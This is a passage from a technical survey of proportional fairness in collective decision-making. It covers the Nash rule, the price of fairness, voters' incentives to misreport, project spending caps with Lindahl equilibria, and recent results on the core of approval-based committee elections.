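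Airiau and colleagues give an example in which five employees choose how to divide their company's donation among charities a to e. Three rank them in alphabetical order, Ingrid ranks them e, b, c, d, a, and John ranks them c, a, e, d, b. The table compares three ways of dividing the money. None gives anything to d, which everyone ranks below c.

| Rule | Shares of a, b, c, e (rounded) | PF value if the Borda scores are correct | Worst-case PF value |
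|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 60%, 0%, 20%, 20% | 1.14 | 2.25 |
| Nash rule with Borda scores | 46%, 29%, 26%, 0% | 1 | ∞ |
| Smallest worst-case PF value | 43%, 13%, 25%, 19% | 1.14 | 1.89 |

The Borda version funds b, which four of the five voters rank first or second and which random dictatorship does not fund. But it gives nothing to Ingrid's favourite, e, because the Borda scores treat b as worth three-quarters as much as e to Ingrid. If Ingrid cares only about e, Ingrid gets nothing. The third rule funds both b and e, and loses little if the Borda scores are right.

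The fixed-score rules do give groups a guarantee, which Airiau and colleagues call the *SD-core*, after stochastic dominance. As in the ordinary core, a group can object by proposing a way to spend its share of the budget. But the objection counts only if no member would be worse off under any utilities consistent with their ranking. That is, for each member and each j, the proposal must put at least as much money on the member's top j alternatives as the original lottery does. If the scores fall at every rank, down to 0 for the last, the Nash rule's lottery is always in the SD-core. This is because any such objection would also hold if the scores were the true utilities, and the lottery is in the ordinary core for those utilities.

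This guarantee may not hold if scores do not fall at every rank. Airiau and colleagues give an example with seven voters in which every rank except the last is worth 1. Six of the voters rank a first, but the Nash rule gives 4/7 of the budget to a and 1/7 to each of three other alternatives. The six could spend 6/7 of the budget on a, and all of them would prefer that whatever their utilities.

A lottery fails the SD-core only if a group would certainly gain by leaving, whereas it fails the core of Ebadian and colleagues if a group might gain. Airiau and colleagues describe the SD-core, their own condition, as somewhat weak. They describe the other as so strong that it can be met only for trivial sets of ballots, which is why Ebadian and colleagues approximate it. Random dictatorship is always in the SD-core, but in the example with a common second choice, all the voters together could object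 to it under the stronger condition by a factor of 99.

With fixed scores, an alternative's share can also fall when a voter ranks it higher. In one example with six voters and Borda scores, c gets 2.4% of the budget, but its share falls to zero if a voter with the ranking b, a, c moves c above a. This puts a last on that ballot, so the rule gives more to b. The increase helps another voter, who ranks c first and b second, so there is less reason to spend on c.

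An application to French politics shows how much the assumed scores can matter. Airiau and colleagues construct rankings roughly consistent with survey data from the 2017 elections, in which 18% of voters put the left-wing La France Insoumise first and 23% the far-right Rassemblement National. With Borda scores, the Nash rule gives neither party any seats and gives 46% of the seats to the conservative Les Républicains, the first choice of 18%. Borda scores treat a moderate second choice as worth three-quarters of a favourite. Supporters of the excluded parties may disagree, but they cannot express this in a ranking. For a parliament, this seems a good reason to prefer the rule that minimises the worst case, which never leaves out a party that somebody ranks first.

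### When voters rank whole outcomes

The logarithm disappears if ballots contain more information. In *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting*, Song and Nguyen (2026) study groups that choose a set of projects, or another single outcome, within a budget, where each voter ranks whole outcomes. An outcome is in the core if no alternative that costs a fraction f of the budget is preferred to it by more than a fraction f of the voters. A core outcome may not exist, but Song and Nguyen prove that some outcome always meets a weaker condition, in which the limit is 6.24 times f instead of f. This factor holds for any number of outcomes, and the previous best was 32.

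The logarithmic lower bound does not apply when voters rank whole outcomes, because such a ranking shows directly whether a voter would support an objection. In the model of Ebadian and colleagues, voters rank single alternatives. Their ballots often leave open which of two lotteries they would prefer, so the rule has to allow for every possible answer.

Song and Nguyen get the result by adapting Lindahl equilibrium, which normally requires utilities. They give voters random incomes, which smooths out jumps in demand, and require agreement only where prices are positive. The equilibrium gives a lottery over outcomes, and in each possible outcome the core condition, weakened by a constant factor, protects some of the voters. Every voter has at least a 63% chance of being protected with a factor of 2, and at least a 95% chance with a factor of 4. Song and Nguyen then convert the lottery into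 a single outcome that protects everyone, but with a larger factor of 6.24. This guarantee is still loose, because an alternative that costs a tenth of the budget could have the support of up to 62% of the voters and still be left out.

No method can guarantee a factor below 2 from rankings alone. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) shows that when voters instead approve candidates for a committee, some committee always meets the core condition exactly.

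Assumptions about how rankings arise can also give better guarantees than the worst case allows. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) models rankings as random and studies the Borda rule and the Copeland rule, which compares alternatives in pairs. It shows that both then achieve total utility within a constant factor of the best possible, however many alternatives there are. A similar assumption might help with proportional fairness, since the layered example depends on every voter separating good alternatives from bad ones at the same unfavourable rank.

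## What does proportional fairness cost in total welfare and in truthful voting?

In the shared room, the Nash rule gives the three voters a total utility of 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 11/6. Spending all the hours on table tennis gives a total of 2, so the Nash rule loses about 8% of the largest possible total. In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) named this kind of loss the price of fairness, which is the fraction of total utility that a group gives up by choosing a fair outcome over the one with the largest total.

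The price of fairness depends on the units of utility, although the Nash rule's choice doesn't. If we multiply voter 3's utilities by 100, the rule picks the same timetable, but that timetable's total utility is now 51.3, while spending all the hours on quiet reading would give the largest total, 100. The price has risen from 8% to 49%, so it is meaningful only where people's utilities share a unit. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, give as examples the healthy years that patients gain from donated kidneys, the delays that airlines suffer, and money.

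### The worst case with approval ballots

Approval utilities also have a natural common unit, because a voter's utility is the share of the budget that goes to projects they approve. *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice* (Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron, 2020) examines how much total utility a rule must give up to guarantee each of n voters a utility of at least 1/n.

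Suppose ten voters approve the same project, and another hundred voters each approve a different project of their own. Total welfare is highest, at 10, when the whole budget goes to the shared project. A rule that guarantees each voter that 1/110 of the budget goes to projects they approve has to spend 100/110 of the budget on the hundred single-supporter projects, which leaves 1/11 for the shared one. The total is then 10 × 1/11 + 100 × 1/110 = 20/11, or 18% of the maximum. Larger versions of this example show that no rule with the 1/n guarantee can guarantee more than 2/√m of the maximum, where m is the number of projects.

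The Nash rule comes very close to this limit, and the reason is its guarantee to groups. Suppose a₁ voters approve the most popular project. By average fair share, their utilities average at least a₁/n, so they add up to at least a₁²/n. Now set those voters aside and find the project with the most supporters among the rest. If it has a₂ supporters, their utilities add up to at least a₂²/n. Continuing until no voters remain gives a total of at least

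(a₁² + a₂² + …)/n,

where the a's add up to n. The largest possible total is a₁. Michorzewski and colleagues calculate that the ratio of the two is never below 2/√m − 2/m. With 100 projects, the Nash rule always achieves at least 18% of the maximum, and no rule with the 1/n guarantee can promise more than 20%.

In the worst case, the stronger group guarantees reduce total welfare no more than the individual guarantee does. They can also increase it, because a large group that gets its fair share usually contributes much of the total. The egalitarian rule meets the individual guarantee but ignores the size of groups. If 1,000 voters approve one project and 99 others each approve a different project of their own, the egalitarian rule gives each project 1% of the budget and achieves 1.1% of the maximum total welfare. The Nash rule gives the popular project 91% of the budget and achieves 91%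 of the maximum.

### Typical losses

The worst cases arise only with unusual ballots, so Michorzewski and colleagues simulated elections with 2 to 100 projects and 10 to 1,000 voters, drawing 500 elections for each combination of sizes. In the *spatial* model, voters and projects are random points in a square and each voter approves the nearest projects. In the *independent* model, every approval is a separate random draw. In the *clustered* model, each voter's preferences are a noisy copy of one of three rankings. For 50 projects and 1,000 voters, the table shows total utility as a percentage of the maximum, with the lowest of the 500 results in brackets.

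| Rule | Spatial | Independent | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian | 93% (70%) | 99% (98%) | 98% (95%) |
| Nash | 85% (66%) | 96% (93%) | 92% (86%) |
| Egalitarian | 72% (57%) | 95% (92%) | 78% (54%) |

In the simulations, the Nash rule loses far less welfare than in the worst case, where its total for 50 projects is only about 24% of the maximum. But the simulated voters approve about half of the projects on average, so it is easy to find projects that many of them like. In the worst-case example, each voter approves a single project, and a real electorate of single-issue voters might be closer to that example than to the simulations.

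The *conditional utilitarian rule* gives each voter control of 1/n of the budget and splits that share equally among whichever of the voter's approved projects have the most supporters overall. Its total welfare is never below the Nash rule's, because the Nash rule's allocation can also be divided into equal shares, one per voter, with each share spent only on projects that voter approves, and the conditional utilitarian rule has the highest total welfare of any such allocation.

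The extra total can leave voters with few allies worse off. Suppose three voters approve {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}, and a fourth approves {b, c, d}. The conditional utilitarian rule gives 75% to a, which leaves the fourth voter with a utility of 0.25 and achieves 92% of the maximum total. The Nash rule gives 62.5% to a, which leaves the fourth voter with 0.375 and achieves 88%.

### Between the two rules

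A group can balance proportional fairness against total welfare by maximising the sum of u^α over the voters' utilities u, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the utilitarian rule, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the Nash rule. Michorzewski and colleagues prove that if a fraction f of the voters approve a common project, those voters' average utility is at least f^(1/(1−α)). This guarantee weakens as α increases, but the guaranteed fraction of the maximum total welfare rises from order m^(−1/2) under the Nash rule to order m^(−(1−α)/(2−α)).

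At α = 1/2, the rule maximises the sum of the square roots of utilities. In the earlier example with seven park supporters and three library supporters, it gives the library 15.5% of the budget, while the Nash rule gives it 30%. The guarantee at α = 1/2 is only 0.3² = 9%. Total utility is 91% of the maximum, compared with 83% under the Nash rule. Within this family, only the Nash rule gives every group of voters a say over a proportional part of the budget.

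### Dividing a resource between people

Bertsimas and colleagues studied a broader class of problems, in which n people share some resource and the set of possible utilities is convex. Suppose that each person could get a utility of 1 if the outcome suited them perfectly. The proportional fairness inequality then limits the loss. If the outcome with the largest total gives k people a utility of 1 and everyone else nothing, the ratios of those k people's utilities to their fair ones add up to at most n, so their fair utilities average at least k/n. Everyone else has at least 1/n. The fair total is at least k²/n + (n − k)/n, and dividing it by the largest total, k, gives

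k/n + 1/k − 1/n.

This fraction is smallest at k = √n, where it equals 2/√n − 1/n. Bertsimas and colleagues proved that no problem of this kind has a larger loss. For 100 people, the fair outcome can lose up to 81% of the maximum total welfare, but the loss is small for small groups.

The formula is exact only when n is a square number. For two people it gives a maximum loss of 8.6%, but Cao and colleagues showed that the true maximum is 6.7%. This loss occurs in a vote between two alternatives in which voter 1 has utilities 1 and 0, and voter 2 has utilities 0.27 and 1. The Nash rule gives the first alternative a share of 68%, for a total utility of 1.18, while choosing that alternative outright gives 1.27.

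The loss is larger when some people can gain much more than others. If one person would gain 1,000 from the whole of a resource and nine others would gain 1 each, the Nash rule divides it equally and loses 90% of the maximum total. Cao and colleagues prove that the price of fairness is highest in cases like this, where one person's maximum gain is large and everyone else's is tiny. Whether 90% is too much depends on what the units mean. Many people would accept such a loss to avoid leaving nine patients untreated, but not to avoid disappointing nine people with a mild preference.

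### Hiding support

A rule that uses voters' reports can also give voters a reason to misreport. In the earlier example with three projects, the four voters approve {1}, {1, 3}, {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Voter 2 can do better by approving only project 3 instead of both 1 and 3.

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 64% | 18% | 18% | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
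| Voter 2 approves only project 3 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last four columns show the voters' true utilities. By lying, voter 2 gets the whole budget spent on projects they like.

The contributions in the Lindahl equilibrium show how. Each voter controls 25% of the budget. When voter 2 is honest, 19.5 of their 25 points go to project 1 and 5.5 go to project 3. Voters 1 and 3 would pay for project 1 anyway, so voter 2 moves all 25 points to project 3. Voter 3 then no longer has a reason to pay for project 2, and voter 4's money also moves to project 3. This is free-riding, as when voter 1 gained in the shared room by understating how much they liked music.

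A group could try to deter free-riders by excluding them from whatever they claimed not to want. That would work here, because voter 2 would get only 0.5 without project 1. Exclusion always makes lying pointless under the egalitarian rule. But Aziz and colleagues show in *Fair mixing* that the Nash rule can still be manipulated in some cases, even with exclusion.

### No lie can more than double a voter's utility

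Aziz and colleagues showed in their 2026 work on approximate strategyproofness that a voter who lies under the Nash rule can at most double their utility. Until then, it was unknown how much a liar could gain. The proof uses the inequality that defines proportional fairness. Let p be the lottery when voter i is honest, q the lottery when voter i lies, and r the lottery the rule would choose if voter i did not vote.

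1. Without voter i, the rule maximises the product of the others' utilities, so this product is at least as large at r as at p.
2. The lottery q is proportionally fair for the ballots that include the lie. In a move from q to r, the n ratios therefore add up to at most n, and the other n − 1 voters' ratios average at most n/(n − 1). Hence the geometric mean of the others' utilities at q is at least (n − 1)/n times its value at r.
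3. Together, these facts show that a move from p to q multiplies the others' geometric mean by at least (n − 1)/n. Their ratios for that move therefore add up to at least (n − 1)²/n.
4. The lottery p is proportionally fair for the true utilities, so all n ratios for the move from p to q add up to at most n. This leaves at most n − (n − 1)²/n for voter i.

The last expression equals 2 − 1/n. Aziz and colleagues prove the bound of 2 with slightly looser estimates. The bound holds for all utilities with diminishing returns, and it extends to groups of voters who lie together, who cannot all more than double their utilities.

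In large elections, a voter can come close to doubling their utility by lying. Aziz and colleagues describe a family of examples that show this. In one, 20 voters choose among projects x, y₁, y₂ and y₃. Nine voters approve only x, eight approve all three y projects, and three approve x together with one y project each. Under honest voting, x gets 57% and each y project gets 14%, so the voter who approves x and y₁ has a utility of 0.71. If this voter drops x from their ballot, the money of the eight voters who approve all three y projects moves to y₁. Then x gets 55%, y₁ gets 45%, and the voter's utility is 1. With many more y projects, the voter's honest utility falls towards 1/2, while lying still yields 1.

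No rule with comparable guarantees does better. Aziz and colleagues prove that under any rule that satisfies average fair share, or that maximises a sum of strictly concave functions of the voters' utilities, some voter can multiply their utility by a factor arbitrarily close to 2 by voting untruthfully. Some fair rules do much worse. The *maximum payment rule* gives the most popular project the shares of all the voters who approve it, sets those voters aside and repeats. In an example with 100 voters, one voter raises their utility from 0.02 to 0.49 by approving a project they don't like. That project then overtakes the most popular one, which frees other voters' money for the project they do like.

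To measure the gains from lying in less contrived elections, Aziz and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random ballots for each of several electorate sizes and computed every voter's best lie. The table shows the largest factor by which any voter could gain by lying, averaged over elections with 100 voters and ten projects. The *fair utilitarian rule* resembles the maximum payment rule but gives more weight to voters who have not yet spent their shares.

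| Rule | Independent | Spatial | Noisy rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Fair utilitarian | 1.17 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Egalitarian | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| Maximum payment | 2.52 | 1.79 | 1.29 |

In essentially every election under the Nash rule, some voter could gain by lying, but even the voter with the most to gain usually gained less than 20%. The largest gain across elections was typically around 50%, compared with 100% to 200% under the fair utilitarian rule. These calculations assume that the liar knows everyone else's ballot. A real voter has to guess and can end up worse off. For example, a voter who withdraws support from a project that others were not going to fund will lose that project.

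### Two out of three

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2003), in *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences*, showed that with approval ballots no rule can be strategyproof, meaning that voters never gain by lying, while also being Pareto optimal and guaranteeing each of n voters a utility of 1/n. They conjectured that this holds even if the rule only has to give every voter more than zero. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2021 in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*. According to Brandt's slides on the same result, the theorem applies whenever there are at least four projects and six voters.

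A voting rule can have any two of the three properties. The utilitarian rule is Pareto optimal and strategyproof, but it can leave voters with nothing. The Nash rule lacks only strategyproofness, and the conditional utilitarian rule lacks only Pareto optimality.

Voting honestly is optimal under the conditional utilitarian rule because approving a project can only move other people's money towards it. Leaving out a project you like can only send that money elsewhere, and adding one you dislike can only attract money to it. But the outcome can be inefficient. Suppose five voters approve {a}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. Project a has three supporters and the others have two each, so the rule gives 60% to a, 20% to b, and 10% each to c and d. Moving the money from c to a and from d to b would raise the first voter's utility from 0.6 to 0.7 and leave everyone else's unchanged, because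 each of the others would lose 10 percentage points from one project they like and gain 10 from another.

In this example the waste is small, and the rule usually achieves high total welfare. Its weakness is fairness to groups, where its worst-case shortfall from average fair share grows in proportion to the number of voters. For approval ballots, the choice is therefore between a rule under which well-informed voters can gain modestly by lying and one under which nobody gains by lying but minorities have weaker protection.

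### Strategyproof rules for rankings

Requiring strategyproofness weakens the proportional fairness guarantee more when voters rank the alternatives. The best rule has a worst-case PF value of order log m, but Ebadian and colleagues prove that every strategyproof rule has one of at least order √m.

Their proof uses Salvador Barberà's (1978) theorem that any strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike is a random mixture of two kinds of procedure. One draws a voter at random and picks their r-th choice with a fixed probability w_r, which can't increase with r. The other draws two alternatives at random and chooses between them according to how many voters prefer each. Rules that treat voters or alternatives unequally can't achieve a better worst case.

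Now suppose that every voter ranks the same alternative c in position r, and the other alternatives take turns in the remaining positions. The second procedure rarely draws c, so c gets a share of at most w_r + 2/m. If everyone approves exactly their top r alternatives, c would give each voter a utility of 1, but the rule gives them only about w_r + (r + 2)/m. To keep the PF value at α or below, the rule therefore needs

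w_r ≥ 1/α − (r + 2)/m

for every r, because the common choice could be at any rank. When we add up these requirements over all the ranks where they are positive, the sum is roughly m/(2α²). The probabilities w_r add up to 1, so α must be at least about √(m/2).

A rule without this constraint could give c half of the budget because everyone agrees on it. But if a rule moves money towards alternatives that other voters support, a voter can influence where other people's money goes and may gain by lying.

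The *harmonic rule*, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues proposed in 2015, comes close to the limit. Half the time it picks an alternative uniformly at random. Otherwise, it draws a random voter and picks their r-th choice with probability proportional to 1/r. Each voter therefore controls 1/n of the total probability. With ten alternatives, 22% of that share goes to the voter's first choice and 7% to their last. Lying would only shift the larger percentages to alternatives the voter likes less.

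Ebadian and colleagues show that the rule's worst-case PF value is at most 2√(m·H_m), where H_m = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m is about the natural logarithm of m. Each half of the rule handles one kind of objection. If many voters rank an alternative near the top, the second half gives that alternative a substantial share. If most voters rank it low, the uniform half gives a reasonable total share to the alternatives that each of those voters likes at least as much.

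For 100 alternatives, the harmonic rule guarantees a proportional fairness factor of about 46, where lower is fairer. Random dictatorship, which is also strategyproof, can reach 99, while the best rule without that constraint never exceeds 8.8. The lower bound on a strategyproof rule's worst case is only 6 at this size, so it doesn't prove a gap. It does prove one for very long lists. With 10,000 alternatives, the worst case is at least 69 for a strategyproof rule and at most 14 for the best rule overall. Strategyproofness adds much less to the worst-case loss of total utility. When each voter's utilities add up to 1 and there are m alternatives, the best rule loses a factor of order √m and the harmonic rule loses one of order √(m log m).

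### Reasons to take part

Under the Nash rule, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, but never by abstaining. If the rule chooses r without voter i and p when voter i takes part, then the product of everyone's utilities is at least as large at p as at r. The product of the other voters' utilities is at least as large at r as at p, so voter i's own utility must be at least as large at p as at r.

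This matters most when the money comes from the voters. Under the utilitarian rule, library supporters who give to a common fund see their money spent on the park, so they do better to keep it. *Funding Public Projects* proves that the Nash rule gives people strong incentives to take part in such a fund. Brandt lists the incentive to contribute as a property that the Nash and conditional utilitarian rules have and the utilitarian rule lacks.

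Suppose each of the four voters in the free-riding example has €100 to give. If voter 2 stays out, the Nash rule divides the other €300 equally between projects 1 and 2, so €150 goes to a project that voter 2 likes. Voter 2 could raise this to €250 by giving their own €100 to it directly. If they join the fund and vote honestly, €328 goes to projects 1 and 3, because their ballot also redirects some of the other voters' money. If they join and approve only project 3, all €400 goes to those two projects.

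## What happens when projects have spending caps or cannot be divided?

A playground needs no more money once it is finished, and a small charity can hire only so many people in a year, a limit donors call its room for more funding. The guarantees to groups described so far assume that any project can use the whole budget. When projects have caps, the Nash rule still selects a proportionally fair outcome, but that outcome can fall outside the core.

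### One cap and three voters

Kroer and Peters show the failure with three voters who each hold 2 units of money. Voters 1 and 2 both value project 1, which is capped at 3 units. Voter 1 also values project 2, voter 2 also values project 3, and voter 3 values only project 4. Voters get a utility of 1 for each unit spent on a project they value.

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Project 4 | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
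|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash rule, no cap | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Nash rule, cap of 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Objection by voters 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Lindahl equilibrium, cap of 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

Without the cap, the 4 units that belong to voters 1 and 2 go to project 1. The cap frees one of these units. Spending it on project 4 would raise voter 3's utility by half, from 2 to 3, whereas splitting it between projects 2 and 3 would raise the utilities of voters 1 and 2 by only a sixth each. The Nash rule therefore spends it on project 4. But voters 1 and 2 could use their own 4 units to get 3.5 each instead of 3. Kroer and Peters note that zero utilities don't cause the problem, since it also occurs if voters get 10 per unit from the projects they value and 1 from the others.

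The capped outcome (3, 0, 0, 3) still passes Kelly's percentage test against every feasible plan. Mixing two plans that respect the caps gives another plan that respects them, so maximising the product is still equivalent to proportional fairness. But the proof that a proportionally fair outcome is in the core no longer works, because it scales the group's objection up to the whole budget and applies the percentage test to the result. Here, scaling up (3, 0.5, 0.5, 0) gives (4.5, 0.75, 0.75, 0), which has an average ratio of 1.17 but breaks the cap. Without scaling, the objection has an average ratio of only 0.78, because voter 3 would lose everything.

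The Nash rule can't fail by very much, though. Kroer and Peters credit Kamesh Munagala and colleagues with the result that the capped Nash outcome x is in the 2-approximate core. To see why, suppose a group with a fraction θ of the voters could use its share of the money to at least double every member's utility, by a plan z. For each project, take the larger of its funding under z and 1 − θ times its funding under x. The combined plan respects the caps and costs no more than the whole budget. Members' utilities at least double, and everyone else keeps at least a fraction 1 − θ of theirs, so the average ratio is at least

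2θ + (1 − θ)² = 1 + θ².

This is above 1, which contradicts proportional fairness. The same calculation shows that no group can raise all its members' utilities by more than a factor of 2 − θ. For voters 1 and 2 the limit is 4/3, and their actual gain is 7/6.

### Overcharging for a popular project

Under the usual price formula, each unit of a project that a voter values costs them their budget divided by their utility. At (3, 0, 0, 3), this price is 2/3 for every voter. Voters 1 and 2 together pay 4 for project 1, which costs only 3. The extra unit covers the shortfall on project 4, which costs 3 but receives only 2 from voter 3.

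A Lindahl equilibrium rules out this transfer, because the prices for each funded project must add up to its cost. Kroer and Peters keep the equilibrium definition and add only that voters can't demand more of a project than its cap. In the example, voters 1 and 2 each face a price of 1/2 for project 1 and 1 for their own private project. They each spend 1.5 on the 3 units of project 1 and their remaining 0.5 on their private project. Voter 3 pays the full price for 2 units of project 4.

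The equilibrium is always in the weak core, where a group can object only if every member strictly gains. The proof doesn't scale anything up. If every member of a group prefers a plan z to the equilibrium, then z costs each of them more than their budget at their own prices, since otherwise they would have demanded it. Their total payment for z would therefore exceed their combined budgets. But people's prices for each project add up to at most 1 per unit, so this total is at most the cost of z. Hence z costs more than the group has.

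With caps, the equilibrium may also leave money unspent and fall outside the full core. Suppose two voters each have a budget of 0.5. Voter 1 values only a project capped at 0.25, and voter 2 values only an uncapped project. If nobody pays for a project they don't value, the equilibrium spends 0.25 on the first project and 0.5 on the second. The other 0.25 is unspent, although spending it on the second project would benefit voter 2. Kroer and Peters prove that such an equilibrium spends the whole budget and is in the full core if, for each voter, the caps on the projects they value add up to at least the combined budgets of everyone who shares a valued project with them.

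The equilibrium also no longer determines each voter's utility. Suppose two voters with 1 unit each both value a shared project with a cap of 1, and each also has a private project. If voter 1 pays for the whole shared project, voter 2 can spend everything on their private one, which gives utilities of 1 and 2. The reverse is also an equilibrium, and so is every other way of splitting the cost of the shared project.

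### Computing an equilibrium with caps

In 2016 Fain and colleagues asked whether a computer could efficiently find a Lindahl equilibrium when projects have caps. Nobody knew how to find even a core allocation efficiently until Kroer and Peters answered the question almost a decade later. Adding the caps to the program that maximises Nash welfare gives the faulty outcome above, so Kroer and Peters add them to their program for voters' contributions instead. The two programs select the same lotteries when there are no caps, but only the contributions program selects an equilibrium when there are.

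The program works because a binding cap lowers every supporter's price for the project by the same percentage, until the payments just cover the cost. In the main example, project 1 costs voters 1 and 2 half as much per unit of utility as their private projects do. In the example with many equilibria, the common discount selects the one in which the two voters split the cost of the shared project equally. Kroer and Peters don't claim to have shown that the program always selects the fairest equilibrium.

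The program also provides the first existence proof for these equilibria that doesn't use a fixed-point theorem. As in the uncapped case, a computer can only approximate the shares. Kroer and Peters tested a standard solver on real participatory budgets, in which residents vote on public spending. The slowest case, from Warsaw with 14,897 voters and 134 projects, took less than 14 minutes to solve.

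Caps can also represent diminishing returns. If the first €100,000 for a park does more good per euro than the next €100,000, we can treat the two amounts as separate projects, each with a cap of €100,000. Kroer and Peters use this method to compute core allocations for utility functions made up of straight segments. They leave open whether these allocations are Lindahl equilibria, because the method can give a voter different prices for different segments of the same project.

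Goel, Jiang and Zhou (2026) show in *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* that a similar discount can repair the Nash rule itself. They multiply the utility that voters get from a project by a weight between 0 and 1, which can be below 1 only if the project is fully funded. An outcome is in the *Nash core* if, for some such weights, it has the largest product of weighted utilities, even compared with plans that break the caps. In Kroer and Peters's example, the right weight for project 1 is 1/2. Voters 1 and 2 then each have a weighted utility of 3/2 + 1/2 = 2, the same as voter 3, and an extra unit for any project would add the same amount to the sum of logarithms.

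Goel and colleagues prove that every outcome in the Nash core is in the weak core. Suitable weights exist whenever each group of voters approves more than its share of the money could buy, and the resulting outcomes are also optimal in Kroer and Peters's program. The weights are calculated to make the payments balance, so nobody has to report them. But this means the weighted product isn't an independent reason to think the outcome is fair.

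### Choosing whole projects

Some projects, such as bridges, are usually funded in full or not at all. The simplest model of such choices is a committee election, in which voters fill a fixed number of seats and each candidate is either in or out. A group with a fraction f of the voters can object to a committee if there is a set of candidates, filling at most a fraction f of the seats, that every member of the group prefers to the whole committee.

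Every member of an objecting group must gain, because otherwise some elections would have no acceptable committee. Suppose four voters each want a different candidate and there are two seats. The two voters left out are together entitled to one seat, and they could use it to elect one voter's candidate without making the other worse off. If that counted as an objection, every possible committee would face one.

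Even with this requirement, the core can be empty. Suppose two towns share three seats. Each town has three voters and its own candidates a, b and c. Voters get no utility from the other town's candidates, and their utilities for their own town's candidates are as follows.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second voter | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third voter | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

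One of the towns gets at most one seat. If a holds it, the second and third voters both prefer c, and they can object because two of the six voters are entitled to one of the three seats. Likewise, two voters prefer a if b holds the seat, and two prefer b if c holds it. Every committee therefore faces an objection.

Approval ballots avoid this cycle. Suppose each voter approves the two candidates they give positive utility. If a holds the town's only seat, the first and third voters already have a candidate they approve. Only the second voter would gain from a change, and one voter is entitled to only half a seat, which is not enough to claim another candidate. For almost a decade, the central open question in this field was whether approval ballots always allow a committee in the core.

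### Why the obvious rule fails

*Proportional approval voting*, which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, gives the committee 1 point for the first winner a voter approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. These points add up to roughly the logarithm of the number of approved winners, so the rule is a counterpart of the Nash rule. It also fails because a candidate can take only one seat.

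*Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) gives an example with three voters and 18 seats. Voters 1 and 2 both approve the same ten candidates, and each also approves one candidate nobody else approves. Voter 3 approves eight others. Thiele's rule elects the ten shared candidates and all eight of voter 3's. But voters 1 and 2 are entitled to 12 seats, enough to elect all 12 candidates that either of them approves. Each would then have 11 approved winners instead of 10.

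*The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (2025) shows that core committees always exist when there are at most eight seats. The proof uses Thiele's rule, with suitable tie-breaking.

### Rounding a divisible solution

Another approach lets candidates hold fractions of a seat, finds a Lindahl equilibrium, and rounds it to a committee of whole candidates. In the two towns with approval ballots, if each of the six candidates holds half a seat, every voter has a utility of exactly 1. No three whole candidates can achieve this, because one town gets at most one of them and some voter there approves none of the winners.

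According to Kroer and Peters, Munagala and colleagues proved in 2022 that rounding a Lindahl equilibrium gives an outcome within a factor of 9.27 of the core. But they couldn't compute the equilibrium, and their polynomial-time method, whose number of steps stays manageable as elections grow, guaranteed only a factor of 67.37. Kroer and Peters have since shown how to approximate the equilibrium efficiently.

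Other results leave utilities unchanged but let a group object only if it is larger, by some factor, than its proposal would normally require. For approval ballots, this factor was down to 16 by 2020, and rounding a Lindahl equilibrium reduced it to 3.65 in 2025.

Becker and colleagues instead ask when a fractional core solution can be rounded to a whole committee that is also in the core. They group voters with the same ballot into one type. With at most five types, a whole committee can provide any list of whole-number utilities that a fractional committee can. They can therefore round each voter's utility in a core solution down to a whole number and find a whole committee that provides these utilities. This committee is also in the core, because a voter with a utility of 2.7 who objects to getting only 2 must be offered at least 3, which they would also have preferred to the fractional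 committee.

With six types, the two towns are an exception, which can be resolved by giving one voter 0 instead of 1. That voter is entitled to only half a seat, so they can't object alone, and any larger group that could object could also have objected to the fractional committee. A computer search found 50 basic exceptions for six types, all of which can be resolved this way, and 54,985 for seven types. Most of the seven-type exceptions either cannot arise from a Lindahl equilibrium or can be resolved the same way, and the remaining 298 needed a further argument.

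Goel and colleagues use a similar combination of the Nash core and computer checks to prove that a core committee exists for up to eight voters of equal weight. The limit applies to individual voters, so the result doesn't cover large electorates with eight types of ballot.

### The general answer

In September 2026, Becker and colleagues proved that a committee in the core always exists for approval ballots, whatever the number of voters, candidates and seats. Their proof corrects the overcharging. Each voter has 1 unit of money, and a seat costs n/k. A voter pays only winners they approve and keeps a reserve at least as large as their largest payment. A committee is in the core if payments exist such that

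- no winner receives more than n/k in total;
- the supporters of any losing candidate hold less than n/k in reserve between them.

To see why, suppose a group wants to elect a different set of candidates T, in which every member approves at least one more candidate than they do among the current winners. Suppose also that each member pays the current winners in T what they pay now, and pays their whole reserve to each new candidate they approve. Every member gains more approved candidates than they lose, and their reserve is at least as large as any of their current payments, so each member would pay at least 1 in total. But each candidate in T would collect at most n/k, and each new candidate would collect less than that. The group is therefore too small to be entitled to |T| seats.

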